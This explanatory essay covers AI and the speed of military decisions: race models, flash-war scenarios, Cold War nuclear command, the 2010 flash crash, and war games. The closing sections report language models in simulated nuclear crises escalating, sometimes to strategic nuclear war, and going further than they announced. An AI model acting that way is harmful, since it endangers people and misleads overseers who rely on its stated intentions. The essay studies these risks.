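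Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Each chooses a safety level of one-half, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With five teams, the safety level falls to one-fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose full safety and the risk disappears. So in this model, better relations between rivals can reduce the danger even without a signed agreement.

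More surprisingly, when both teams with maximum enmity know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a rival close behind takes more risks. The repeated game depends on a different kind of information: states hold back only because they can see whether the rival has kept its word. In practice the two kinds may be hard to separate, since an inspector who can read a weapon's settings will probably also learn how good the weapon is. Unlike the repeated game, the race also ends, so there is no later round in which to punish a cheat.

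Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race between two firms with no finish line. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with pacing, in which the firms race only up to a point and then wait for safety research to catch up. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its strategy alone. At moderate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in the trust dilemma, and when the risk is high, only pacing is an equilibrium.

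The result for high risk is more hopeful than any result in the two-state game. This is probably partly because the danger depends on the leading firm, which can reduce it for both firms by pausing, whereas a state that keeps its decisions at human pace can't remove the danger its rival has created by delegating. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

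Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models a race between two firms in which a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain level of technology. If detection is slow enough, racing forever can be an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. The model also allows each firm to suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms would have preferred to stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

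Both papers model firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to rivalry between the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states directly and works out how severe the dangers must be before pausing serves a state's own interest. It finds that a frontrunner may be able to pause from a position of strength, while a laggard may cut corners to close the gap. The two-state game gives both sides the same scores, so it leaves out this difference.

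All these models concern building AI, which may be easier to restrain than using it in command. Building the most advanced systems takes large computing centres, which are hard to hide. But a state could drop an approval step in an afternoon, and its rival might not find out until the weapon fired. That delay corresponds to a long detection time in the repeated game.

### The belief that the faster side wins

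In the two-state game, the slower state gets the worst score, which matches a widely held military doctrine. John Boyd, an American air force colonel, described combat as a contest between two cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A force that completes its cycle first changes the situation before its enemy has finished responding to the old one. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that armed forces want AI that operates at "machine speed" partly to complete this cycle faster than their opponents.

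In 2016 Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority only where events move faster than humans can react, as in cyber and electronic warfare. But he added that a competitor more willing to delegate might force it to reconsider. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) quotes Work asking how the country would respond if a rival's machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad".

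Paul Scharre, a former American soldier at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, calls the result an "arms race in speed", though he prefers to describe the competition as a security dilemma. If two rivals both cut their decision time from ten minutes to one, neither becomes faster than the other, and each has nine fewer minutes to notice a mistake. Scharre does not think this is an arms race in the usual sense, which requires defence spending to rise abnormally fast, typically by more than 10 per cent a year. In 2020 the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. That figure is old, and spending is a poor guide to delegation anyway, because removing an approval step costs almost nothing.

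The doctrine is most persuasive when deciding is the slowest part of a fight. When ships are a few miles apart, or when the weapon is computer code, an attack arrives almost at once, and the side that decides ten seconds sooner may win. Deciding in one second instead of ten makes little difference when a missile takes twenty-five minutes to arrive. Flash wars are therefore more likely at short range and in computer networks than between distant missile forces.

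### How a flash war would unfold

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, described how interacting weapons could start a war. Their example is a severe political crisis in which two states have deployed swarms of armed drones close to each other. Suppose the swarms are over a disputed strait, and each navy has allowed its own to defend itself without waiting for approval. (The timings and the details of what each swarm does are invented.)

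Suppose low sun flashes off a drone's wing, and the opposing swarm's software classifies the flash as a rocket motor. The swarm would have less than a second to react to a real rocket, so it immediately scatters, jams the other side's radio links and moves its armed drones into range. Its designers considered all three steps defensive.

The rival's software has no information about the sunlight. It detects a swarm that has suddenly scattered, jammed communications and moved closer, as it would at the start of an attack. The rival's own drones may be destroyed if they wait to fire, so the software has them shoot at the nearest drones in the swarm.

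The false alarm has produced a real attack, and the swarm that mistook sunlight for a rocket fires back. Each side's response then triggers the other's. Suppose each reply takes two seconds and is a fifth larger than the attack that provoked it. After a minute, the thirtieth reply is about 237 times as large as the first shot. If each reply were a fifth smaller instead, the exchange would die out, and all the shots together would total only five times the first.

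Whether the fighting grows or fades depends on the two sides' combined tendency to escalate. If one system responds with 50 per cent more force than it received, and the other with 40 per cent less, each full round is 10 per cent smaller than the last and the fighting fades. So one cautious system can stop the spiral. But that system also takes more damage than it inflicts, and a commander who believes that the faster and harder-hitting side wins will not want it. Each navy keeps its software secret, so neither can find out beforehand how the two systems will interact. Altmann and Sauer point out that armed forces cannot test or train for such encounters.

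People intervene late because the duty officers get an alarm after a few seconds and need perhaps a minute to make sense of it. By then many of the drones have gone, and some may have hit a ship with a crew. An officer can order the swarm to stop, but if only one side stops, it may lose the ships its swarm was protecting. Both sides would have to agree to stop together while their communications are jammed. Each side's records also indicate that the other started it, since one system logged a rocket and the other logged an attack, so the officers may sincerely give their governments opposite accounts.

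Runaway reactions between programs happen in civilian life. Altmann and Sauer recall that two sellers' pricing algorithms drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. The price climbed for weeks until one seller stepped in, and nobody bought the book. Share prices fell far faster in the American "flash crash" of 2010, but a stock exchange has the authority to suspend trading for everyone. Scharre observed in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such safeguard.

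The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes that states create a circuit breaker by treaty. Software on every side would track an escalation score, based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the score rose too fast, all AI-enabled weapons would pause or scale back their attacks, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening. *Preventing a flash war* acknowledges that an aggressor might reach its goals without setting off the pause. A harder problem is that states would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain by quietly disabling its own circuit breaker and relying on its rival's.

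Nobody has observed a flash war, and one would require several conditions together. Altmann and Sauer say that it would not occur against an adversary without autonomous weapons. Ships and bases have long had defences that can fire at incoming missiles without human approval, but these fire only within tight limits and do not manoeuvre against each other, so their record is little evidence of how two swarms would behave.

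### What might hold commanders back

Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) examines two characteristics of autonomous weapons. The weapons may let armed forces act faster, but they may also reduce human control over choices on the battlefield. A military that wants speed does not necessarily want to give up control to get it.

Horowitz, a political scientist, argues in his 2026 article that many predictions of disaster require states to act against their own strong wish to control escalation. Leaders avoid limiting their own options, and armed forces like full control over their weapons, especially those that can cause mass destruction. They also want systems that work, and a system with serious safety flaws does not work. The fear of losing control can therefore restrain deployment even without a treaty. In the two-state game, a government that feared its own software enough would value delegating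 alone at −1 instead of 2, so it would no longer delegate to get ahead.

Scharre agrees that such incentives exist, but doubts that they are always strong enough. Armed forces accept accidents as part of their work, and accidents accounted for nearly a third of deaths among American service members between 2006 and 2020. Armed forces also take short cuts when they are in a hurry. The programme that developed the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The managers did not know how large the risk was, and the pressure to deliver made them less likely to find out.

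This weakens the argument from fear, because people are restrained only by dangers they perceive. Horowitz himself expects a period of hype early in a technology's life, when users overestimate it and check less carefully for errors. Later they may trust it too little. During the hype, a state might see a prisoner's dilemma while its more cautious rival sees a trust dilemma. The cautious state would then expect the other to delegate, and might delegate first.

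Horowitz expects nuclear-armed states to be more careful with AI if they are confident of their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The game supports this expectation. Suppose both states have missile submarines that an attacker can't find. A state that holds while its rival delegates might then score −2 instead of −5. The lone delegator would gain no real advantage but still risk accidents, so it would score −1. If both delegate, each still scores −3. Holding is now the better choice whatever the rival does.

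But AI could undermine that confidence. Drones might track mobile missile launchers, and sensor networks might follow submarines through narrow waters. Horowitz doubts such tracking will work well enough to disarm a state, since launchers move before a strike can reach them and the sea is very hard to watch. He also says there is too little evidence so far to test any of these claims.

### From the battlefield to the decision on war

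Even if drones fight each other at machine speed, a government could automate the defence of a ship and still leave the decision to go to war to its cabinet. Horowitz points out that nuclear war plans already allow for rapid defeat in a conventional war, so losing one quickly need not destroy nuclear deterrence. Wars also have political aims that the loss of a thousand drones does not settle. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that people will probably have to suffer and die for wars to end.

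Delegation need not spread upwards by itself, as this objection holds, but faster fighting leaves political leaders less time to decide. Suppose a battle that once took two weeks now takes two hours. The cabinet still has the right to decide whether to escalate, negotiate or give in, but it has only two hours to do so. With two weeks, it could have checked whether the first reports were true, consulted allies and spoken to the enemy. Scharre describes this as a problem of command, in which a country's own forces act faster than its leaders can decide. A United Nations University article makes a similar point about diplomacy and democratic oversight, which are slow by design because they exist to weigh consequences.

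Having less time to decide can also lead a government to delegate more. Horowitz describes how nuclear-armed states might fear losing a conventional war before they could make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. They might respond by planning to launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads land, or by authorizing commanders in advance to launch. At a seminar reported in NTI's *Risky Business*, he warned that the fear of a quick loss could tempt nuclear states to automate their first-strike capability. Time pressure would then have led them to automate the decision on nuclear war, even though nobody had set out to do so.

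Leaders who keep the power to decide may still follow the software, like the head of government in the missile case. *Preventing a flash war* describes a hypothetical case in which commanders with only minutes to respond do the same after a system detects Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land around the border between Poland and Lithuania.

But faster software can also give leaders more time. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), which Horowitz and Scharre wrote with Alexander Velez-Green, warns that the need to fight at machine speed could increase the risk of unintended escalation, but also argues that automation, used properly, could give decision-makers more time in a crisis. If software recognises a missile launch two minutes sooner, the head of government has two more minutes to check it. The government could use that time to deliberate or to launch its own missiles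 earlier.

The pressure to hand high-level decisions to AI should be greatest on a state that could lose everything in the first few hours of a war, such as a small country beside a large enemy, or a nuclear power whose weapons might not survive the first attack. A state that could recover from losing the opening battle can give its cabinet a day to decide what the battle meant.

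## What Cold War nuclear command and automated trading show

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each feared an attack that could destroy much of its arsenal within half an hour, and each spent decades trying to respond faster. Yet as far as anyone knows, neither let a machine decide to launch, which suggests that competition for speed does not always remove people from decisions. In share trading it largely has, because firms compete over thousandths of a second and have handed most decisions made at that speed to software.

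### Planning to launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands. The National Security Archive (2019), an American research institute that publishes declassified documents, has traced how the United States came to plan for it. Around 1960, officials expected new radars to give fifteen minutes' warning of Soviet missiles. Bombers could take off on such a warning and turn back if it proved false, but missiles could not turn back, so officials doubted that the government should launch them on a warning system's evidence alone. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, reportedly told a general that the country would never launch on warning while he held the post, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived.

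Resistance to firing on warning weakened as Soviet missiles improved. In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, judged that it was the best military response to missiles from Soviet submarines but politically unacceptable. Two years later Paul Nitze, a veteran official and arms negotiator, called the idea "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, but admitted that the United States might be forced to adopt it if its missiles seemed even theoretically vulnerable. He was describing the trap in the two-state game. In October 1979 American war planners added an option to launch while under attack.

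The fear was partly mistaken. Von Hippel (2024) recounts in *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers* that, according to Soviet records that emerged later, even in 1991 the country's missiles were not accurate enough to destroy American silos in the way Washington hawks had predicted. The Pentagon had adopted the launch option as an interim measure, but it is still in force. George W. Bush criticised the high alert level as a candidate, and Barack Obama tried to end the policy as president. Neither changed it, although both had the legal authority to do so. This is good evidence that such steps are hard to reverse.

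The president also kept the legal right to decide whether to launch. But General George Lee Butler, who led American nuclear forces in the early 1990s, said that planners had "powerfully biased" the president's decision towards launching before the first warhead arrived. Their instructions required them to plan for destroying 80 per cent of the enemy's nuclear forces, and they could not promise that if the president waited. The target therefore reduced the president's control in practice, even though no AI was involved.

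### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, two days after the new war plan took effect, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. A west coast radar had apparently detected a missile from a submarine. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom's memo of that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), records that the duty officers considered bringing Brzezinski and the defence secretary into the call, as they should have, but did not.

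On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. Software that simulated an attack for a test had somehow reached the live warning display. Ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, but the president was not on board. The alarm ended once officers found that the satellites and radars had detected nothing.

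Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alarms of the following June in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). NORAD's computer constantly sent the other command posts a test message giving the number of attacking missiles as zero, and a faulty chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 3 June, the screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more eighteen seconds later. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The screens cleared, then showed missiles coming from Soviet territory. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment in the same way to find the fault, which set off the alarm again.

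Officers recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The lack of sensor detections was probably the most useful clue. Satellites and one set of radars sent their data straight to Strategic Air Command as well as through NORAD, so its officers could check the computer's numbers against that data. Having a human in the loop would have helped much less in 1980 if the only evidence had come from the faulty machine. The head of government in the missile case has no other person or source to check against.

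Hart and Goldwater also counted how far warnings travelled between January 1979 and June 1980:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Routine conferences on sensor readings | 3,703 |
| Conferences on a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessments involving senior commanders | 4 |
| Attack conferences involving the president | 0 |

People therefore filtered out a great many false signals before any reached the president. There was no real attack in the period, so the figures can't show how often the same people would have dismissed a true warning. Hart and Goldwater raised this concern, asking whether crews busy hunting for a computer fault could have dealt with a real attack that followed it.

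Officials and scholars have disagreed about how close the alarms came to causing a war. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country was never close, because people had evaluated the data correctly at every stage. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, assured President Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible mistake. But the GAO, the audit office of Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that officers might have gone further if the same faults had occurred during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. His argument is hard to rebut, since all the alarms of 1979 and 1980 came when neither side expected an attack.

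Even the best-known story from these alarms has an uncertain date. Brzezinski was woken at three in the morning and told of 250 missiles, then of 2,200. He was a minute from phoning Carter when he learned it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dates the incident to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 1980. The figure of 2,200, though not 250, looks like the result of a chip that turned zeros into twos.

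### Petrov's judgement

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to decide what to tell his superiors. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, so an American attack did not seem absurd. Petrov treated the report as false because he reasoned that a country starting a nuclear war would fire far more than five missiles. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, attributes the false alarm to sunlight reflected off cloud tops, which a computer program should have filtered out.

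A programmer could have turned Petrov's reasoning into a software rule to distrust any warning of an attack by fewer than, say, fifty missiles. But somebody would have had to think of the rule beforehand, and a rival that learned of it could have attacked with forty-nine. Petrov could handle a case the designers had not foreseen because he had a general idea of how wars start.

It is less certain that Petrov prevented a war. Introducing her 80,000 Hours interview with Scharre, Rodriguez says that a report of an attack would almost certainly have led to retaliation. This assumes that Soviet leaders would have launched on warning. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, argues in *Does Russia have a launch-on-warning posture?* (2019) that the Soviet Union had chosen to absorb an attack before retaliating. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* says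 instead that the Soviet command system was built around launch on warning. Too few Soviet documents are public to settle this. If Podvig is right, a mistaken report from Petrov would have frightened Soviet leaders but not necessarily caused a launch.

Neither side did much to encourage this kind of judgement. Petrov's superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him over his paperwork. Von Hippel quotes Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, on two episodes in which warning crews took eight minutes to cancel a false alarm. The protocol allowed three minutes, and their commanders fired them on the spot. An air force that fires crews for checking too long will eventually have crews who check less, even though a person still approves every warning.

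### What Perimeter automated

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation. They responded with Perimeter, a 1980s command system often called the Dead Hand. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, describes sensors that detected nuclear explosions by measuring ground tremors, flashes of light and air pressure. If the sensors detected explosions and the system could no longer reach the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could fire special command rockets. These would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles, even if their crews were dead.

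On this account, Perimeter automated the gathering of evidence for an attack and the delivery of the order, but left the step between them to the duty officers. The National Security Archive therefore calls it semi-automatic. RAND, the American research organisation, describes an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. The two descriptions are compatible because the officers in the bunker were not national leaders, but readers of RAND's description could easily conclude that no people were involved.

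It is also unclear how much choice the officers would have had. They would have been underground and out of contact, with instruments indicating that their country was under nuclear attack. They could have refused, as Petrov in effect did, but unlike the Americans in 1980 they would have had little to check the instruments against. According to the journalist David Hoffman, Blair was uneasy that so much automation left the launch to so few people.

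Accounts of its purpose differ too. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes an article in *Wired* in which two Russians familiar with the system said that its designers wanted to restrain their own side. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait out an ambiguous warning instead of launching at once. If so, delegating the decision about what to do after the leaders were dead reduced the pressure on them to launch on warning. This fits Podvig's view of Soviet strategy and is a counterexample to the idea that delegating one decision always leads to delegating others. However, the account rests on the recollections of a few insiders.

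Perimeter may have stayed in operation after the Soviet Union collapsed. The National Security Archive says only that it may have operated into the early 1990s, but retired general Viktor Yesin said in an interview reproduced by Russian Defense Policy that it still works and that Russia has improved it.

### Why neither side is known to have automated launch

People were fast enough, at least against missiles launched from Soviet territory. By the 1970s, satellites gave the United States 25 to 30 minutes' warning of such an attack, and its own missiles needed about seven minutes to get clear after an order. That left roughly 18 to 23 minutes to check the warning, reach the president and decide. A missile from a submarine arrives in about half the time, which leaves eight minutes at most. In one scenario the Pentagon studied in 1981, the first submarine missiles would have left only three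 and a half minutes, and no combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough. The Reagan administration had a clear motive to automate, but it chose to improve its communications instead.

Officials also knew that their machines made mistakes. A White House analyst reported in 1969 that half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false. The military was much more willing to act automatically when it could undo the action. Until June 1980, for example, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had standing orders to alert the bomber force at any sign of an attack. After the chip failed, commanders told him to check NORAD's data against the sensors before raising the alert, under most conditions. In this small case, the military reversed itself and put back a human check that slowed the procedure.

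Both states had other ways to make sure they could retaliate. The United States had submarines that an attacker could not find, and the Soviet Union put many of its missiles on mobile launchers. This supports Horowitz's expectation that states confident that they can retaliate will be more careful about automation.

Leaders also wanted to keep the decision to retaliate for themselves. A 1978 Pentagon study observed that a president could make that decision in a few minutes, but that policy should not require one so fast. Even an uncertain threat of retaliation could deter an attack, without a machine to carry out the threat. President Reagan's nuclear directive told officials not to rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while leaving Soviet planners unsure what the United States would do.

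Some of these reasons may not last. If missiles arrive sooner, people may no longer be able to respond in time, and as software becomes more accurate, officials will find it harder to argue that it can't be trusted. Leaders' wish to stay in charge and the safety of submarines are firmer grounds for expecting restraint to continue, because they do not depend on computers being unreliable.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

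In August 2019, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States consider an AI system that could detect an attack and direct the response, using decisions that leaders had made in advance. They argued that Russian and Chinese hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI were shrinking the time in which American leaders could detect an attack, choose a response and order it. Because of this "attack-time compression", the president might no longer have time to make a considered decision and transmit it.

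Lowther and McGiffin borrowed Perimeter's nickname for their title, but Perimeter was meant to act only after warheads had landed and leaders had stopped communicating. Lowther and McGiffin were worried about the minutes before impact, when a false alarm looks the same as an attack. A machine that acts in those minutes has to judge correctly whether a warning is real, and Odom complained in 1979 that the warning systems were not good enough.

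The proposal met immediate opposition. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described it as a plan to give AI control of the launch button and noted that it resembled the Soviet system. In September, *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) accepted that Russia was fielding new and threatening weapons but argued that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". The American government did not take up the idea and has since committed to keeping a person involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

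A Soviet program from the 1980s suggests how the decisions made in advance could go wrong. As Scharre told Rodriguez, VRYAN was an intelligence system meant to predict a surprise American attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks and the whereabouts of senior officials. The KGB rewarded its agents for sending in reports, so much of the data they sent was worthless, and faster computers would not have fixed that. No one could have measured the system's accuracy either, because the attack it was supposed to predict never happened.

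The proposal still shows that the pressure for speed did not end with the Cold War. Two experts saw a rival's weapons improve and concluded that the president could no longer respond quickly enough. The idea's failure is evidence of restraint, but it would be stronger evidence if the United States had no submarines.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index had already fallen some 300 points that day amid worries about Greek debt. Shortly after 2.40 p.m. it fell about 600 more in five minutes, leaving it almost 1,000 points, or 9 per cent, down. It closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which summarises the official investigation by the two federal regulators of shares and futures.

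The investigators found two crises, one in futures and one in individual shares. At 2.32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set it to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next minute would be 900.

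High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. In one fourteen-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If the fast traders tripled volume to 30,000 contracts a minute by passing them around, for example, the program would sell 2,700 a minute, even though no new buyer had appeared. The price kept falling until an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price began to recover.

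A second crisis then hit individual shares. As prices swung sharply, many firms' trading systems paused so that staff could find out what was happening. So many buyers had left the market that some sell orders were matched with placeholder bids of one cent, which nobody had expected to honour. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of moments earlier.

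The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, in its article on flash wars, calls high-frequency trading the primary driver of the crash, while MarketWatch's summary blames the seller's algorithm. The sequence of events suggests that both contributed. The seller's program sold without regard to price, and the high-frequency traders made demand look stronger than it was. Human investors also pushed prices down further by selling in alarm.

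### Why exchanges can stop and armies cannot

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far too fast. The New York Stock Exchange introduced market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987. They were not triggered in May 2010, because after 2.30 p.m. only a fall of 20 per cent would have set them off. Regulators then added pauses for individual shares, and later price bands that block trades at prices too far from the recent average. They also lowered the market-wide threshold, so a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 now stops trading for fifteen minutes. This happened four times in March 2020.

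The pause has to apply to everyone. In Chicago, all trading stopped for five seconds, which gave buyers a chance to return. In the share market, firms stopped one at a time, and those still trading had almost no buyers left.

Exchanges can pause all trading at once because regulators have legal authority over every trader and the trades pass through computers that the exchanges control. They also undid much of the damage of the 6 May 2010 crash by cancelling the most extreme trades. Rival militaries answer to no common authority, share no computer that someone could switch off, and cannot reverse the sinking of a ship. They also have no shared record of events. The regulators' *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) appeared twelve days after the crash and drew on trading records, but someone investigating a clash between two navies could not expect to get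 comparable records from both sides.

### Rare decisions and routine ones

The regulators limited the damage that fast trading could do, but they did not return trading to people. Markets are therefore the better evidence that competition for speed can remove people from decisions, and that people stay out even when an authority has the power to bring them back. This evidence is limited because software also made trading cheaper, so firms might have adopted it without any race.

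Nuclear command is evidence that rivals can stop short of full delegation for decades without a treaty requiring it. But it concerns a single decision. Everyone understood the consequences of that decision, and no American or Soviet leader ever had to make it in response to a real attack. A president can insist on making it personally, but could not approve every shot by the automatic defences of ships and bases. Scharre told Rodriguez that armed forces have seldom used such defences in automatic mode in war, and that American Patriot batteries were involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003.

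Even in nuclear command, people handed much of the routine work to machines. Satellites and computers compared heat signatures with those of known Soviet missiles, and officers discussed what the machines flagged. A government can reserve the launch decision for its leader while software determines which of thousands of signals anyone examines.

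## War games and simulated crises

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, and nobody has observed a flash war, so researchers stage crises. These simulations can provide evidence about how an automated system behaves once it has authority and whether a government would give it that authority. Most recent games put a language model in charge from the first move, so their evidence is almost entirely about how models behave. Only games with human players require anyone to decide how much to delegate.

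### Games played by people

In the war game behind RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players commanded autonomous systems in a conventional conflict and could set how much autonomy those systems had. Players changed these settings to show resolve, much as a government might move troops to a border. The message was presumably that the weapons would fire even if an officer hesitated.

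This reason to delegate is different from the fear of being slower. It would be strongest in a crisis, when governments most want to look committed, but delegating shows commitment only if the rival can tell what the setting is. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation.

RAND's researchers concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to calm a crisis. If a captain turns his ship away to avoid a fight, the opposing captain may recognise the gesture, but targeting software may detect only a change of course. The researchers inferred this from an exploratory game and did not measure it. One game can show that machine speed may cause unintended escalation, but not how often it would. The game also suggested a reason for commanders to keep using crewed forces, which seemed to deter better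 than uncrewed ones.

The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, ran another tabletop game, on uncrewed aircraft and vessels. According to the news site Breaking Defense, the experts who took part concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols for such craft even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated. In the two-state game, that amounts to holding whatever the rival does. But a navy gives up much less by adopting a safety protocol than by forgoing a faster weapon, so this was an easier case.

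### The first games with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models run invented countries and scored how far their actions escalated. All five models escalated in some form, and it was hard to predict when. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

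In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same simulated crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. Players first recommended how much to delegate to a new AI weapon, which could either fire automatically or only help with targeting. Whatever they recommended, the script then announced that the president had chosen automatic fire and that a misfire had caused Chinese casualties, and the players recommended a response. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and gave different answers depending on details of the scenario.

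### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

The most detailed study so far is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of defence studies at King's College London. Payne ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, through a crisis such as a test of an alliance, a contest over resources or the fear of a first strike.

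Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 actions described in words, and Payne scored each action on a scale the models could not see. Complete surrender scored −95, a return to the starting position scored 0 and full strategic nuclear war scored 1,000. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached four points on the scale. Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic weapons threaten the enemy's homeland.

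| | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Tactical use (450 or more) | Strategic threat (850 or more) | Strategic war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, or 20 of the 21. This probably overstates how often a model fired a weapon, because the count includes every action that scored 450 or more, and two of the actions above that score are a strategic nuclear threat and a final nuclear warning. Claude chose the strategic threat in one game and described it as "staying below actual nuclear use". The university's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), used the same percentage for threats, which is the safer reading.

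Strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. Payne had given each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating one to three steps further than the model intended, and did not tell the rival that the extra escalation was a mistake. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and an expanded campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, because a small risk on each action adds up over a long crisis.

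No model made any of the eight possible concessions, even when it was losing. Threats seldom made the other side back down, and the rival de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear-level actions. Claude did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its low-level actions, but went further than announced in most of its more serious ones.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, its highest-scoring action was typically a 175, which stands for a nuclear posture without the use of nuclear weapons, and it lost every game against another model. When the scenario set a final turn, that score typically rose to 900, and it won three-quarters of its games. In two of those games, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop short of a nuclear strike, citing its record of backing down from its threats. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways,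 so the deadline may not explain all of the change. Still, a ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have thought it cautious.

### Asking for a single decision

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI tested models with single multiple-choice questions instead of a long game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those, a model advising a nuclear-armed state could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording and gave every version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

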